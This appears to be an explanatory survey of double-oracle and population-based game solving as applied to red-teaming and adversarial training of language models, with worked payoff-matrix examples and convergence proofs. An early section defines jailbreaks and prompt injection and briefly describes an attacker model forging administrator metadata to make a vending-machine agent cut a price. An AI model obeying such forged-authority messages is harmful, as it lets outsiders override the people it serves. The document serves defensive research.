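# Double-oracle and population-based game solving in adversarial training and red-teaming

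## Attack and defence as a zero-sum game

Double-oracle algorithms solve games between two opponents, typically an attacker and a defender, in which each side has too many options to list. They start with a few options for each side, compute how both sides should play if those were the only ones, and then add each side's best reply to the other's current play. Researchers developed the idea for planning and security problems. Later work replaced the listed options with trained neural networks and kept a growing population of them as training opponents. Companies that build large language models now face a contest of the same form, because they train their models to resist attacks while the attackers keep learning. A company can train each new model to stop whatever attack broke the last one, or it can train against a weighted mixture of old and new attacks. The question connecting double-oracle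 algorithms to this problem is whether training against the mixture produces stronger safeguards.

### Red-teaming and adversarial training

*Red-teaming* is a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often by playing the adversary. This roughly follows the definition in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. People can do this by hand, but in automated red-teaming another model does it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of the same name that OpenAI trained to write attacks on its own products.

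A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to get round the restrictions on a model's output, for example by steering a harmless conversation about debugging towards writing malware. A *prompt injection* works because a language model reads trusted instructions and untrusted text together. In the direct form, the user types something that overrides the application developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker plants an instruction in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else. GPT-Red used prompt injection on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents by sending a message with forged metadata that marked the sender as a trusted administrator.

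A *safeguard* is the trained model, filter, or combination of the two that the defender deploys to stop such attacks. Researchers usually measure it by the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that make the defender fail, as scored by a stated judge. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as lost if at least one attack on it succeeds, so the rate rises with the number of queries they allow.

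*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks made for the purpose, paired with the correct answers. Its standard formula comes from image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misread a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

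Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a picture with correct label y, δ for the attacker's change, S for the set of allowed changes, and L for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that most increases this particular model's loss. The outer minimum is the defence, which finds the parameters that minimise the average loss under these worst-case changes. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and brings the change back into S after each step. Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for small colour photographs kept 46%. Vassilev and colleagues note that this kind of training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs,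 and that generating new attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation.

With language models, the attacker is often itself a trained model. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) first train an attacker alone, then alternate between updating the attacker and the defender.

### Strategies and the payoff matrix

Attack and defence form a *two-player zero-sum game* if each side picks a strategy without seeing the other's and one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats language-model red-teaming as such a game. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender writes a response, and the exchange receives a single reward score, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower.

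Attack and defence fit the zero-sum model imperfectly. A model that refused every request would reduce the attack success rate to zero but be useless, so the game's designer must either include *over-refusal* (refusing harmless requests) in the score or allow only safeguards that keep the model useful. OpenAI's training of GPT-Red is not strictly zero-sum, because the attacker earns its reward for a valid, successful attack, while the defender must both resist the attack and finish the user's task.

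A *pure strategy* is one definite choice. In poker, that might be a complete plan for playing every hand. In red-teaming, it is an entire trained attacker or safeguard, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a game whose options are entire trained policies a meta-game. If each side has finitely many options, a matrix describes the game completely. In the invented example below, rows are safeguards, columns are attacks, and each entry is the attack's success rate against that safeguard in a single attempt.

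| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| D3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The defender picks a row to minimise the matrix entry, and the attacker picks a column to maximise it. (Textbooks usually have the row player maximising.) D4 could represent a model with hardly any protection, and A4 a crude attack that works slightly better than the other attacks on D4 but scores at most 0.3 against every other defence.

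### Chasing the latest attack

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given opponent strategy. The attacker finds it by picking the largest entry in a row, and the defender by picking the smallest entry in a column. In *latest-attack training*, the defender plays a best response to the newest attack, then the attacker plays a best response to the newest safeguard, and the cycle repeats.

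Suppose the defender starts with D4. The largest entry in D4's row is 0.95, for A4, so the attacker chooses A4. The other three safeguards all score 0.3 against A4, so the defender picks one of them, D1, and trains it. So far this is progress, since D1 is better than D4 against every attack in the matrix. The next three rounds go as follows.

| Newest safeguard | Success rates of A1 to A4 | Attacker's reply | Success rates against D1 to D4 | Defender's reply |
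|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | A2 (0.8) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | D2 (0.1) |
| D2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 | A3 (0.8) | 0.4, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 | D3 (0.1) |
| D3 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | A1 (0.8) | 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 | D1 (0.1) |

The defender is back at D1, and the sequence D1, A2, D2, A3, D3, A1, D1 repeats for as long as both sides continue. Each retraining cuts the current attack from 0.8 to 0.1, but the next attack then reaches 0.8 against the new safeguard. A developer who kept only the figures from before and after each retraining would see only successes. A fixed benchmark would not help much either. One consisting of A4 alone would show a single drop, from 0.95 to 0.3, and then no further change, while the worst case stayed at 0.8 throughout.

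*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces this kind of failure to the assumption of transitivity behind *self-play*, which is that a version that beats its predecessor will also beat all earlier versions. In self-play, a learner trains against copies of itself or, more broadly, attacker and defender train against each other at the same time. Transitivity fails in rock-paper-scissors, for example. The matrix is partly transitive, because the other safeguards all improve on D4, and partly cyclic, because D1, D2 and D3 form a cycle.

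### Mixed strategies and the value of the game

The cycle passes through three useful safeguards and discards two of them each time. Suppose the defender keeps all three and draws one at random for each attempt, with probability one third each. This is a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over pure strategies. The attacks now succeed at these average rates:

- A1: (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.433
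- A2: (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.433
- A3: (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.433
- A4: (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.3

The exact figure for the first three is 13/30. Mixing attacks does not help the attacker, because the result of a mixture is an average of these four numbers.

In general, if the defender plays row *i* with probability $x_i$ and the attacker plays column *j* with probability $y_j$, the expected success rate is

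$$x^{T}Ay = \sum_i \sum_j x_i\, a_{ij}\, y_j$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the entry in row *i* and column *j*.

No other mixture guarantees the defender a lower rate. Suppose the attacker chooses A1, A2 and A3 with probability one third each. D1 then concedes (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.433, D2 and D3 concede the same average because their three rates are the same numbers in a different order, and D4 concedes 0.9. The defender therefore cannot bring the rate below 0.433 against this attacker. The two equal mixtures, which leave out D4 and A4, form a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing only its own strategy, and 0.433 is the *value of the game*.

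That every finite zero-sum game has such a value is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928:

$$\min_x \max_y\; x^{T}Ay \;=\; v \;=\; \max_y \min_x\; x^{T}Ay$$

On the left, the defender commits to a mixture and the attacker replies knowing its probabilities; on the right, the attacker commits first. By the theorem, the game's value is the same in either order. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) also shows that the Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game are exactly the pairs of mixtures in which each side maximises its worst-case expected payoff. Finding an equilibrium is therefore the same task as finding the mixed defence with the best worst-case payoff.

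Without mixing, the outcome depends heavily on who moves first. Against the best single safeguard, the attacker's success rate can still reach 0.8, while the best single attack, A4, guarantees only 0.3. Karlin and Peres (2015) note in *Game Theory, Alive* that such a gap is usual when players cannot randomise. With mixing, the defender can hold the expected success rate to 0.433, and the attacker can guarantee the same rate. The defender's guarantee holds even if the attacker learns the probabilities, provided the attacker cannot see which safeguard was drawn. However, the guarantee is an average. When D1 is drawn, attack A2 still works 80% of the time, which matters if the attacker can try again.

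For a matrix of this size, a linear program finds the equilibrium. It chooses the defender's probabilities $x_i$, which add up to one, to minimise a number *v* such that $\sum_i x_i a_{ij} \le v$ for every attack *j*. The matrices of real games, however, are usually too large to write out. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2018) gives the example of an explosive device hidden in one of *n* boxes, each with its own search cost. The hider has *n* pure strategies, but the searcher has one for every order of opening the boxes, which makes 3,628,800 for ten boxes. Yet if the searcher knows how likely each box is to hold the device, the best response is easy to compute, because it is to open the boxes in descending order of probability divided by cost. A procedure that returns an exact or approximate best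 response is called an *oracle*, and in red-teaming it is usually a training run. The double-oracle algorithm uses one oracle for each side to solve the game without the full matrix.

### Exploitability

How far a strategy falls short of the equilibrium guarantee is its *exploitability*: how much worse than the value of the game it does against an opponent that plays a best response. For a defender's mixture *x* this is

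$$\max_j \sum_i x_i\, a_{ij} \;-\; v$$

The equal mixture of D1, D2 and D3 has an exploitability of zero. D4 has an exploitability of 0.95 − 0.433 = 0.517, and each of the other three on its own has 0.8 − 0.433 = 0.367. Latest-attack training therefore lowers exploitability from 0.517 to 0.367 in one round and does not lower it further.

The value *v* is normally unknown, but it cancels out when the shortfalls of a defence and an attack are added together. The best attack on D1 achieves 0.8 and the best defence against A2 concedes 0.1, so the shortfalls of D1 and A2 add up to 0.7 whatever *v* is. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls this sum NashConv and defines exploitability as the sum divided by the number of players. Calculating either still requires a search for the best responses, and a search that misses the strongest attack makes a safeguard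 look better than it is.

Results against familiar opponents are a poor substitute for measuring exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard reinforcement-learning method on Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. The agent lost an average of 0.72 per game to a strong opponent, but that result didn't show how exploitable it was. Its NashConv was 4.78, or 2.39 per player, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player that picks its moves at random.

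### The question in three parts

The central question is whether training a defender towards a mixed equilibrium leads to a lower attack success rate against a best-responding attacker than training it against the latest attack, given the same training effort and over-refusal rate. The answer depends on which opponents the defender trains against, whether the process converges, and whether the deployed safeguard must itself be random.

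According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), self-play in game-playing AI can cycle and leave agents unable to handle earlier versions of themselves. Training against a uniform mixture of all past policies avoids this, but wastes many games on opponents too weak to learn from. In the matrix, a uniform mixture of the four attacks would spend a quarter of the training on A4, which has the same payoff against D1, D2 and D3, whereas the equilibrium gives A4 no weight. A mixture also needs variety, because ten attackers that all use the same trick amount to a single column. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning algorithm tends to collapse the attacker's diversity as training goes on.

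Theoretical results and recent experiments differ on convergence. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating best responses can fail to converge even for a linear classifier. The proof uses features so weak that the attacker can push their average across the decision boundary. The defender retrains on the shifted data and reverses the sign of its weight on such a feature. The attacker then pushes the other way, and the weight flips again. With enough of these features, training never converges.

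Results with language models have so far been more encouraging. *CHASE* (2026) trained attacker and defender against each other's newest version for three rounds, and the average harm score on five held-out attacks fell from 0.272 to 0.162 to 0.115. Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of a training run against defenders from other stages, and found the later attackers almost uniformly better against all of them. The defenders' robustness on held-out tests also rose fairly steadily. Cycling is therefore not inevitable, but three rounds are few, and a fixed set of held-out attacks has the same weakness as the benchmark made of A4. In *CHASE*, the newest attacker's raw success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.62 to 0.76, although its successes became much less convincing and less harmful.

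Adversarial training can fail to converge even when the defender has no need to randomise. The linear-classifier game studied by Balcan and colleagues has an equilibrium in which the defender plays one fixed classifier that ignores the weak features, but training fails to find it. They contrast this with earlier work on a slightly different attacker, which holds back when an attack would not change the prediction. In that game, no equilibrium exists if both sides are deterministic.

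In the invented matrix, the defender does need to mix, and choosing the right opponents is not enough. The safeguards D1, D2 and D3 all tie at 0.433 against the equilibrium mixture of A1, A2 and A3, so a training run against exactly that mixture may return D1, against which A2 scores 0.8. If there were a fifth safeguard, D5, that held every attack to 0.4, the defender would deploy it alone and the value of the game would fall to 0.4. The practical case for equilibrium training depends largely on whether a single neural network can learn to be something like D5.

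## The double-oracle algorithm step by step

### A robot and hidden sensors

The double-oracle algorithm comes from robot planning. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, considered a robot that has to cross a mapped building while an opponent tries to keep it in view. The opponent has placed sensors that the robot cannot detect, so the robot must choose its route in advance. A pure strategy is a route for the robot and a sensor placement for the opponent. The robot is penalized for the distance it travels, with an extra penalty wherever a sensor covers it.

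Both sides have many strategies. Two sensors and 100 possible positions give 4,950 placements, and a fine grid has too many routes to list. Best responses, however, are easy to compute. If the robot knows how likely each placement is, it can calculate the expected cost of each cell on the map and use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the route with the lowest total. The opponent can choose the placement with the highest expected cost if it knows how likely each route is.

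McMahan and colleagues first tried an algorithm with a single oracle, based on a 1962 technique for splitting large linear programs. It adds routes one at a time but includes every sensor placement from the start, which takes too much memory when there are thousands of placements. The double-oracle algorithm adds strategies one at a time for both players.

### The loop

Let *R* be the set of safeguards found so far and *C* the set of attacks found so far. The algorithm starts with at least one of each and repeats three steps.

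1. Solve the restricted game, in which the defender may use only *R* and the attacker only *C*. This gives a mixture *x* for the defender and a mixture *y* for the attacker.
2. Call both oracles. The attacker's oracle returns the best attack on *x*, and the defender's oracle returns the best safeguard against *y*. Both search all strategies, including those outside *R* and *C*.
3. Add the two replies to *R* and *C*. If both were already there, stop.

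The first step is a linear program. With $a_{ij}$ as the success rate of attack *j* against safeguard *i*, the defender's side of it is

$$\min_{x,\,r}\; r \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in R} x_i a_{ij} \le r \;\text{ for every } j\in C,\qquad \sum_{i\in R} x_i = 1,\qquad x_i \ge 0$$

and the attacker's side is

$$\max_{y,\,s}\; s \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j\in C} a_{ij}\, y_j \ge s \;\text{ for every } i\in R,\qquad \sum_{j\in C} y_j = 1,\qquad y_j \ge 0$$

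These two programs are duals, so they have the same optimum, the *restricted value* *r*, and solving one also gives the solution to the other.

The second step also produces bounds on the value *v* of the full game. Let *u* be the success rate of the best attack on *x*, and *l* the rate that the best safeguard concedes to *y*:

$$l = \min_i \sum_{j\in C} a_{ij}\, y_j \;\le\; v \;\le\; \max_j \sum_{i\in R} x_i a_{ij} = u$$

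The upper bound holds because the defender can keep every attack to at most *u* by playing *x*, and the lower bound holds because the attacker can secure at least *l* by playing *y*. The gap *u* − *l* is the NashConv of the pair, the sum of the two sides' shortfalls. A user who doesn't need an exact solution can stop once the gap is small enough, as McMahan and colleagues did.

### A run on the four-by-four matrix

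Here is the algorithm on the invented matrix of safeguards D1 to D4 and attacks A1 to A4, starting from D1 and A1.

| Round | Defender's mixture | Attacker's mixture | Restricted value | Lower bound | Upper bound | New strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | A1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | A2 |
| 2 | D1 | A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | D2 |
| 3 | D1 0.3, D2 0.7 | A1 0.7, A2 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.68 | A3 |
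| 4 | D1 0.636, D2 0.364 | A2 0.364, A3 0.636 | 0.545 | 0.209 | 0.545 | D3 |
| 5 | D1, D2, D3 at 1/3 each | A1, A2, A3 at 1/3 each | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | none |

In round 3, each side has two strategies. The defender picks the probability *p* of D1 that makes A1 and A2 equally successful, so 0.1*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). This gives *p* = 0.3 and a success rate of 0.31 for both attacks. By the same reasoning, the attacker plays A1 with probability 0.7. The attacker's oracle then finds that A3 succeeds at 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68, so A3 enters. Against the attacker's mixture, D3 and D4 would allow success rates of 0.68 and 0.9, so the defender has no better safeguard to add.

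D4 and A4 never enter the restricted game. The restricted value rises when the attacker gains an attack and falls when the defender gains a safeguard, so it is a poor measure of progress. The lower bound can also get worse from one round to the next, as it does between rounds 3 and 4. But earlier bounds remain valid, so after round 4 the full game's value must lie between 0.31 and 0.545.

The oracles return A2, D2, A3 and D3, in that order. Latest-attack training finds the same strategies in the same order, then goes back to A1 and D1 and repeats the cycle. The double-oracle algorithm avoids the cycle only because it keeps the old strategies and recalculates their weights.

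The algorithm saved much time on real planning problems. For a grid of 135 by 113 cells and 92 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues took 8,713 seconds to solve the full linear program, but only 18.3 seconds, over 30 rounds, to solve the problem with two oracles. The linear-program solver was short of memory on that problem, which exaggerates the difference, but on the smallest grid the times were still 56.8 and 1.9 seconds. Their seven test problems took between 14 and 47 rounds. The robot's oracle took at least 90% of the running time. Oracle calls are likely to take most of the time in red-teaming too, because each call is a training run, while the linear program takes a fraction of a second.

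### Why it stops at an equilibrium

The proof has two parts. First, the algorithm must stop if the game is finite, because every round that doesn't end the run adds at least one strategy missing from *R* or *C*, and there are only finitely many to add. *CAP-DO* (2026), which changes only the algorithm's starting strategies, states that the number of expansions is therefore at most the total number of strategies missing from the two players' sets at the start. For the four-by-four matrix this limit is six, and the run above needed four expansions.

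Second, the algorithm can only stop at an equilibrium. Suppose both replies are already in *R* and *C*. Because *x* solves the linear program, every attack in *C* achieves at most *r* against it. The best attack on *x* is in *C*, so *u* ≤ *r*. Likewise, every safeguard in *R* concedes at least *r* to *y*, and the best safeguard against *y* is in *R*, so *l* ≥ *r*. Since *l* cannot exceed *u*, all three numbers are equal. No attack in the full game does better than *r* against *x*, and no safeguard concedes less than *r* to *y*, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium and *r* is the game's value.

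In the worst case, the algorithm adds every strategy and solves the full linear program after solving many smaller ones, so the proof doesn't guarantee speed.

### Approximate oracles

The second half of the proof depends on exact best responses. If each oracle instead returns a reply within ε of the best one, then when neither reply is new, the attacker can get at most *r* + ε against *x*, and every safeguard concedes at least *r* − ε to *y*. Neither side can gain more than ε by switching, so the outcome is an *ε-equilibrium*, as Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021) state in *Online Double Oracle*. The defender's exploitability may be as high as 2ε, because the true value could be as low as *r* − ε.

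Hellerstein and colleagues prove that if one player's oracle always comes within a factor α of the best response, both players can find strategies whose guarantees are within a factor α of the game's value. Their proof uses the ellipsoid method, which is too slow for practical use, so they also give a faster algorithm that repeatedly adjusts weights.

These results help only if ε or α is known, and a training run doesn't provide either value. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses an approximate oracle for one side, so it describes its end point as an "approximate empirical equilibrium".

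In the matrix, if the attacker's oracle misses A3 in round 3, it returns A1 or A2, neither of which is new. The algorithm then stops and reports a success rate of 0.31, although A3 succeeds at 0.68 against the defender's mixture. The true worst case is still at least as bad as any attack the oracle finds, but the defender no longer has a guaranteed upper bound.

### Infinitely many strategies

The termination proof relies on the number of strategies being finite, so it doesn't cover games in which a strategy is a list of real numbers, such as the weights of a network. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extends the algorithm to two-player zero-sum games with closed and bounded strategy sets and payoffs that change continuously with the strategies. The paper proves that for any tolerance ε above zero, the algorithm reaches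 an ε-equilibrium after finitely many rounds, and that each side's mixture then uses finitely many pure strategies.

With a tolerance of zero, the run may never end. The sequence of mixtures always has convergent subsequences, and the limit of each is an equilibrium, but the whole sequence may keep jumping between different limits because best responses are not unique. The gap between the bounds tends to zero, though it may not shrink at every step, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

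In one test game, the first player chooses a number *x* and the second a number *y*, both between −1 and 1, and the first player receives 5*xy* − 2*x*² − 2*xy*² − *y*. At equilibrium, the first player always chooses 0.2, while the second chooses 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22. The algorithm approached the game's value of −0.48 much faster than fictitious play, an older method.

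Later work relaxed the assumptions. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) goes beyond two-player zero-sum games. *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?* (2025) covers games where one player chooses from a combinatorial set and the other from a continuous one, and analyses convergence with approximate best responses. Red-teaming a language model has a similar asymmetry, since prompts are strings of symbols and a safeguard's weights are real numbers.

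### Other ways of using past opponents

Many game-solving methods call the same oracles and differ only in the opponent they pass to them. Latest-attack training passes only the newest opponent, and it cannot converge when no pair of pure strategies forms an equilibrium, as in the invented matrix.

In *fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, each side plays its best reply to the plain average of everything the opponent has played so far, counting repeats. On the matrix, starting from D1 and A1 and letting both sides reply at once, the defender's average after ten rounds is D1 with probability 0.2 and D2 and D3 with 0.4 each. The best attack on this mixture, A1, has a success rate of 0.50. The worst case is still 0.50 after 20 rounds and is 0.46 after 30. The averages approach the equilibrium, but each side repeats the same reply for longer and longer stretches, because a longer history takes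 more new rounds to shift. The double-oracle algorithm found the exact equilibrium in round 5 because it can assign any weight to an old strategy, whereas fictitious play can reduce that weight only by adding rounds of other strategies.

Fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. Dinh and colleagues list its rate as $T^{-1/(n+m-2)}$ after *T* rounds, where *n* and *m* are the numbers of pure strategies. For a four-by-four game the exponent is −1/6, so halving the error bound takes 64 times as many rounds. Whether the true rate is much better, a question known as Karlin's conjecture, was still open when Zhang and Sandholm discussed it in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024). They note that the answer depends on how ties are broken. If an adversary chooses between equally good replies, fictitious play can be extremely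 slow even on diagonal matrices, but a consistent tie-breaking rule makes it fast on the same matrices.

*No-regret learning* adjusts the mixture a little after every round. A player's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the single strategy that would have been best in hindsight, and a no-regret method is one whose average regret per round tends to zero. The standard example is *multiplicative weights*, which multiplies the weight of each strategy by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$ after every round, with a small step size η, and plays strategies in proportion to their weights. If $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the two sides' average mixtures over *T* rounds, their gap follows directly from the regrets:

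$$u(\bar{x}) - l(\bar{y}) = \frac{\text{Regret}_{\text{defender}} + \text{Regret}_{\text{attacker}}}{T}$$

When the two regrets are added, the average success rate over the run cancels because it appears in them with opposite signs. This leaves the success rate of the best attack on $\bar{x}$ minus the lowest success rate of $\bar{y}$ against any safeguard. The average strategies of two no-regret players therefore approach equilibrium. With multiplicative weights, the regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln(n)/2}$, but the player has to keep a weight for each of the *n* strategies, which is impossible when there are too many to list.

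Dinh and colleagues combined the two ideas in *online double oracle*. Each player runs multiplicative weights over only the strategies found so far. In every round, the oracle looks for the best response to the opponent's average play since the last addition. If the reply is new, the player adds it, resets all weights to be equal and starts a new window. When the two players end with $k_1$ and $k_2$ strategies, the gap after *T* rounds is at most

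$$\sqrt{\frac{k_1\ln k_1}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{k_2\ln k_2}{2T}}$$

The bound comes from adding up the regret from each window. A player with *k* strategies at the end has gone through *k* windows, and the *i*-th window, with length $T_i$, contributes at most $\sqrt{T_i \ln(i)/2}$. The total is largest when the windows are about equally long, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{Tk\ln(k)/2}$ that doesn't include the size of the full game.

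With ten strategies on each side, the formula still gives about 18,400 rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.05. That is feasible when each round is a quick weight update, but the basic version also calls the oracle in every round, and 18,400 training runs are too many to be practical. Dinh and colleagues therefore also give a version that adds a strategy only when the regret within the current window passes a threshold. This version has an extra term of $(\sqrt{k_1}+\sqrt{k_2})/\sqrt{T}$ in its bound.

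Online double oracle can also take advantage of a weak opponent, unlike the original algorithm, which finds an equilibrium strategy that only protects against the worst one. In poker experiments against an opponent limited to 20 pure strategies, the online method quickly reached a positive average payoff, which slipped slightly in later rounds. A method that played the equilibrium of its restricted game did worse, and its payoff stayed almost constant.

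Resetting the weights throws away what the player has learned. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start. This is easy to compute because a strategy's total loss over past rounds equals the number of rounds times its loss against the opponent's average mixture. If two existing strategies have weights 2 and 1 and a new one earns weight 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. A reset would have given each a probability of 1/3.

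This improves the bound from order $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$ to order $\sqrt{k/T}$, provided that a sum over the new strategies is no more than a fixed multiple of *k*. A new strategy that takes a share *q* of the play on arrival adds ln(1/(1 − *q*)) to this sum. Wang and colleagues support the condition with measurements but do not prove it in general. Their bound covers only deviations to strategies that the players have already found, so it does not cover an attack that the oracle never finds.

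Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest caution about keeping the full history when oracles are imperfect. They simulated a badly trained reply by replacing a tenth of its moves with random ones, and a reply trained on too few opponents by showing the oracle only ten sampled strategies. In both cases, keeping the full history gave higher exploitability than resetting the weights on two of the three main test games. A version that discounts the history did best on all three, although they picked the discount for each game after seeing the results.

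### Why a small equilibrium does not guarantee speed

All these bounds depend on *k*, the number of strategies the algorithm adds. Users of double-oracle methods hope that *k* stays close to the size of the equilibrium's *support*, the set of pure strategies it mixes. Supports are often small. Dinh and colleagues list 15 games, including a set of 888 trained StarCraft II agents, where the equilibrium mixes three, and a Connect Four game with 1,470 strategies, where it mixes 23. In their random games, *k* levelled off as the full game grew, at a value that depended on the support size. They acknowledge that *k* can equal the total number of strategies in the worst case, and they leave finding a tighter bound as an open problem.

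Zhang and Sandholm showed that the original algorithm can need an enormous number of rounds even when the equilibrium consists of one pure strategy per player. In their *bigger-number game*, both players choose a whole number from 0 to $2^k - 1$, where *k* is the number of binary digits. The player with the bigger number wins one point, or two if it is bigger by exactly one. A player who chooses the largest number never loses, so at equilibrium both choose it. If both start with 0, the best response is 1, because winning by one scores double. The restricted equilibrium is then for both to play 1, the best response to that is 2, and the algorithm climbs one number at a time. When $k = 20$, it needs about a million rounds. Random starting numbers don't help much, since the expected number of rounds is still proportional to $2^k$.

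Such a game has a short description because the players write their numbers one binary digit at a time, and the rules only track whether the numbers are equal so far, differ by one, or differ by more. The number of states is proportional to *k*, while the number of pure strategies is $2^k$. The result is a *partially observable stochastic game*, a game of several moves in which the players may not see the full state. Other games in the paper give the players more information or have a simpler structure, but they are bad cases for the algorithm only if it makes unlucky choices.

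| Type of zero-sum game | Pure strategies per player in the smallest equilibrium | Choices that must go against the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Several moves, state partly hidden | 1 | None, with random starting strategies |
| Several moves, state visible | 1 | Ties between best responses, with random starting strategies |
| Several moves, state visible, each position reached in only one way | 2 | Starting strategies, ties between restricted equilibria, ties between best responses |

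The number of rounds is exponential in *k* in every row. The second row uses a bigger-number game in which every win is worth one point. All larger numbers are then equally good replies, and the algorithm is slow only if its oracle always returns the smallest of them. An oracle that returned the largest would find the equilibrium strategy at once. In the first row, every restricted equilibrium and every best response is unique, so no tie-breaking rule can help.

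The game in the third row consists of *k* separate one-move contests, and chance decides which of them the players face. Against the first player's starting strategy, the second player's choice matters in only one contest. The second player therefore has $2^{k-1}$ equally good replies, and in the worst case the oracle returns them one after another. Adding a reply only if it improves the payoff by some minimum amount prevents this, but it doesn't help in the bigger-number game, where each new reply gains two points.

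The bigger-number game also shows how a common stopping rule can fail. According to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, users usually stop when the value of the restricted game barely changes from one round to the next. If both players start from 0, that value is zero in every round. The rule would therefore end the run almost immediately, even though either player could still gain two points by switching. The gap between the upper and lower bounds would show that the run had not converged.

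Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that the algorithm usually converges within tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even on very large games. It converges slowly in their games because each reply is chosen as the best one against the current mixture, and a strategy that is good against everything may not be the best reply to any mixture until late in the run. In red-teaming, narrow attacks tuned to the current safeguards could similarly keep a more general attack out of the population for many rounds.

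Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that the same difficulty affects every rule that chooses the opponent mixture from the restricted game's payoffs alone. For any such rule and every *N*, there is a symmetric game with *N* strategies on which the rule either never reaches an equilibrium or needs at least *N* − 1 rounds. The proof builds this game one strategy at a time, based on the mixtures the rule chooses. Each new strategy is the best response to the current mixture, was not the best response to any earlier one, and beats every strategy added before it. The last strategy therefore beats all the others and is the equilibrium, and the rule finds it last. The theorem covers the restricted equilibrium, a uniform average and the newest opponent alone, so in the worst case an equilibrium mixture is no faster than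 the cruder choices.

The delay arises because the rule uses only part of the game. On similarly constructed games whose equilibrium mixes *S* strategies, Zhang and colleagues show that another rule can reach the equilibrium within *S* + 2 rounds, but it requires the payoffs of the full game. They also analyse a more practical method. It computes best responses to several mixtures, some of them random, and adds the response that most reduces the *population exploitability*, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the strategies found so far can achieve. On their constructed games, with exact oracles and enough random mixtures, the expected number of added strategies is about 2 + 2*S*, or four when the equilibrium is a single strategy. Each addition takes more computation, however, because the method must compute many candidate responses and estimate the population exploitability with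 each one added.

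## What the oracles compute in physical and network security

Security planners adopted the double-oracle algorithm because their options multiply too quickly to list. On a network of 20 junctions in which a road joins every pair, police can place five checkpoints in about 2 billion ways, and an attacker can choose from about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ routes. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues give these figures in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (2011). They had in mind Mumbai, where police began to schedule a limited number of inspection checkpoints on the city's roads after the 2008 attacks.

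### Checkpoints on Mumbai's roads

Jain and colleagues studied a game in which the defender places *k* checkpoints on roads and the attacker picks a route from an entry point, such as a landing spot on the coast, to one of several targets. If the route crosses a checkpoint, the attacker gets nothing. Otherwise, the attacker gains the target's value and the defender loses the same amount.

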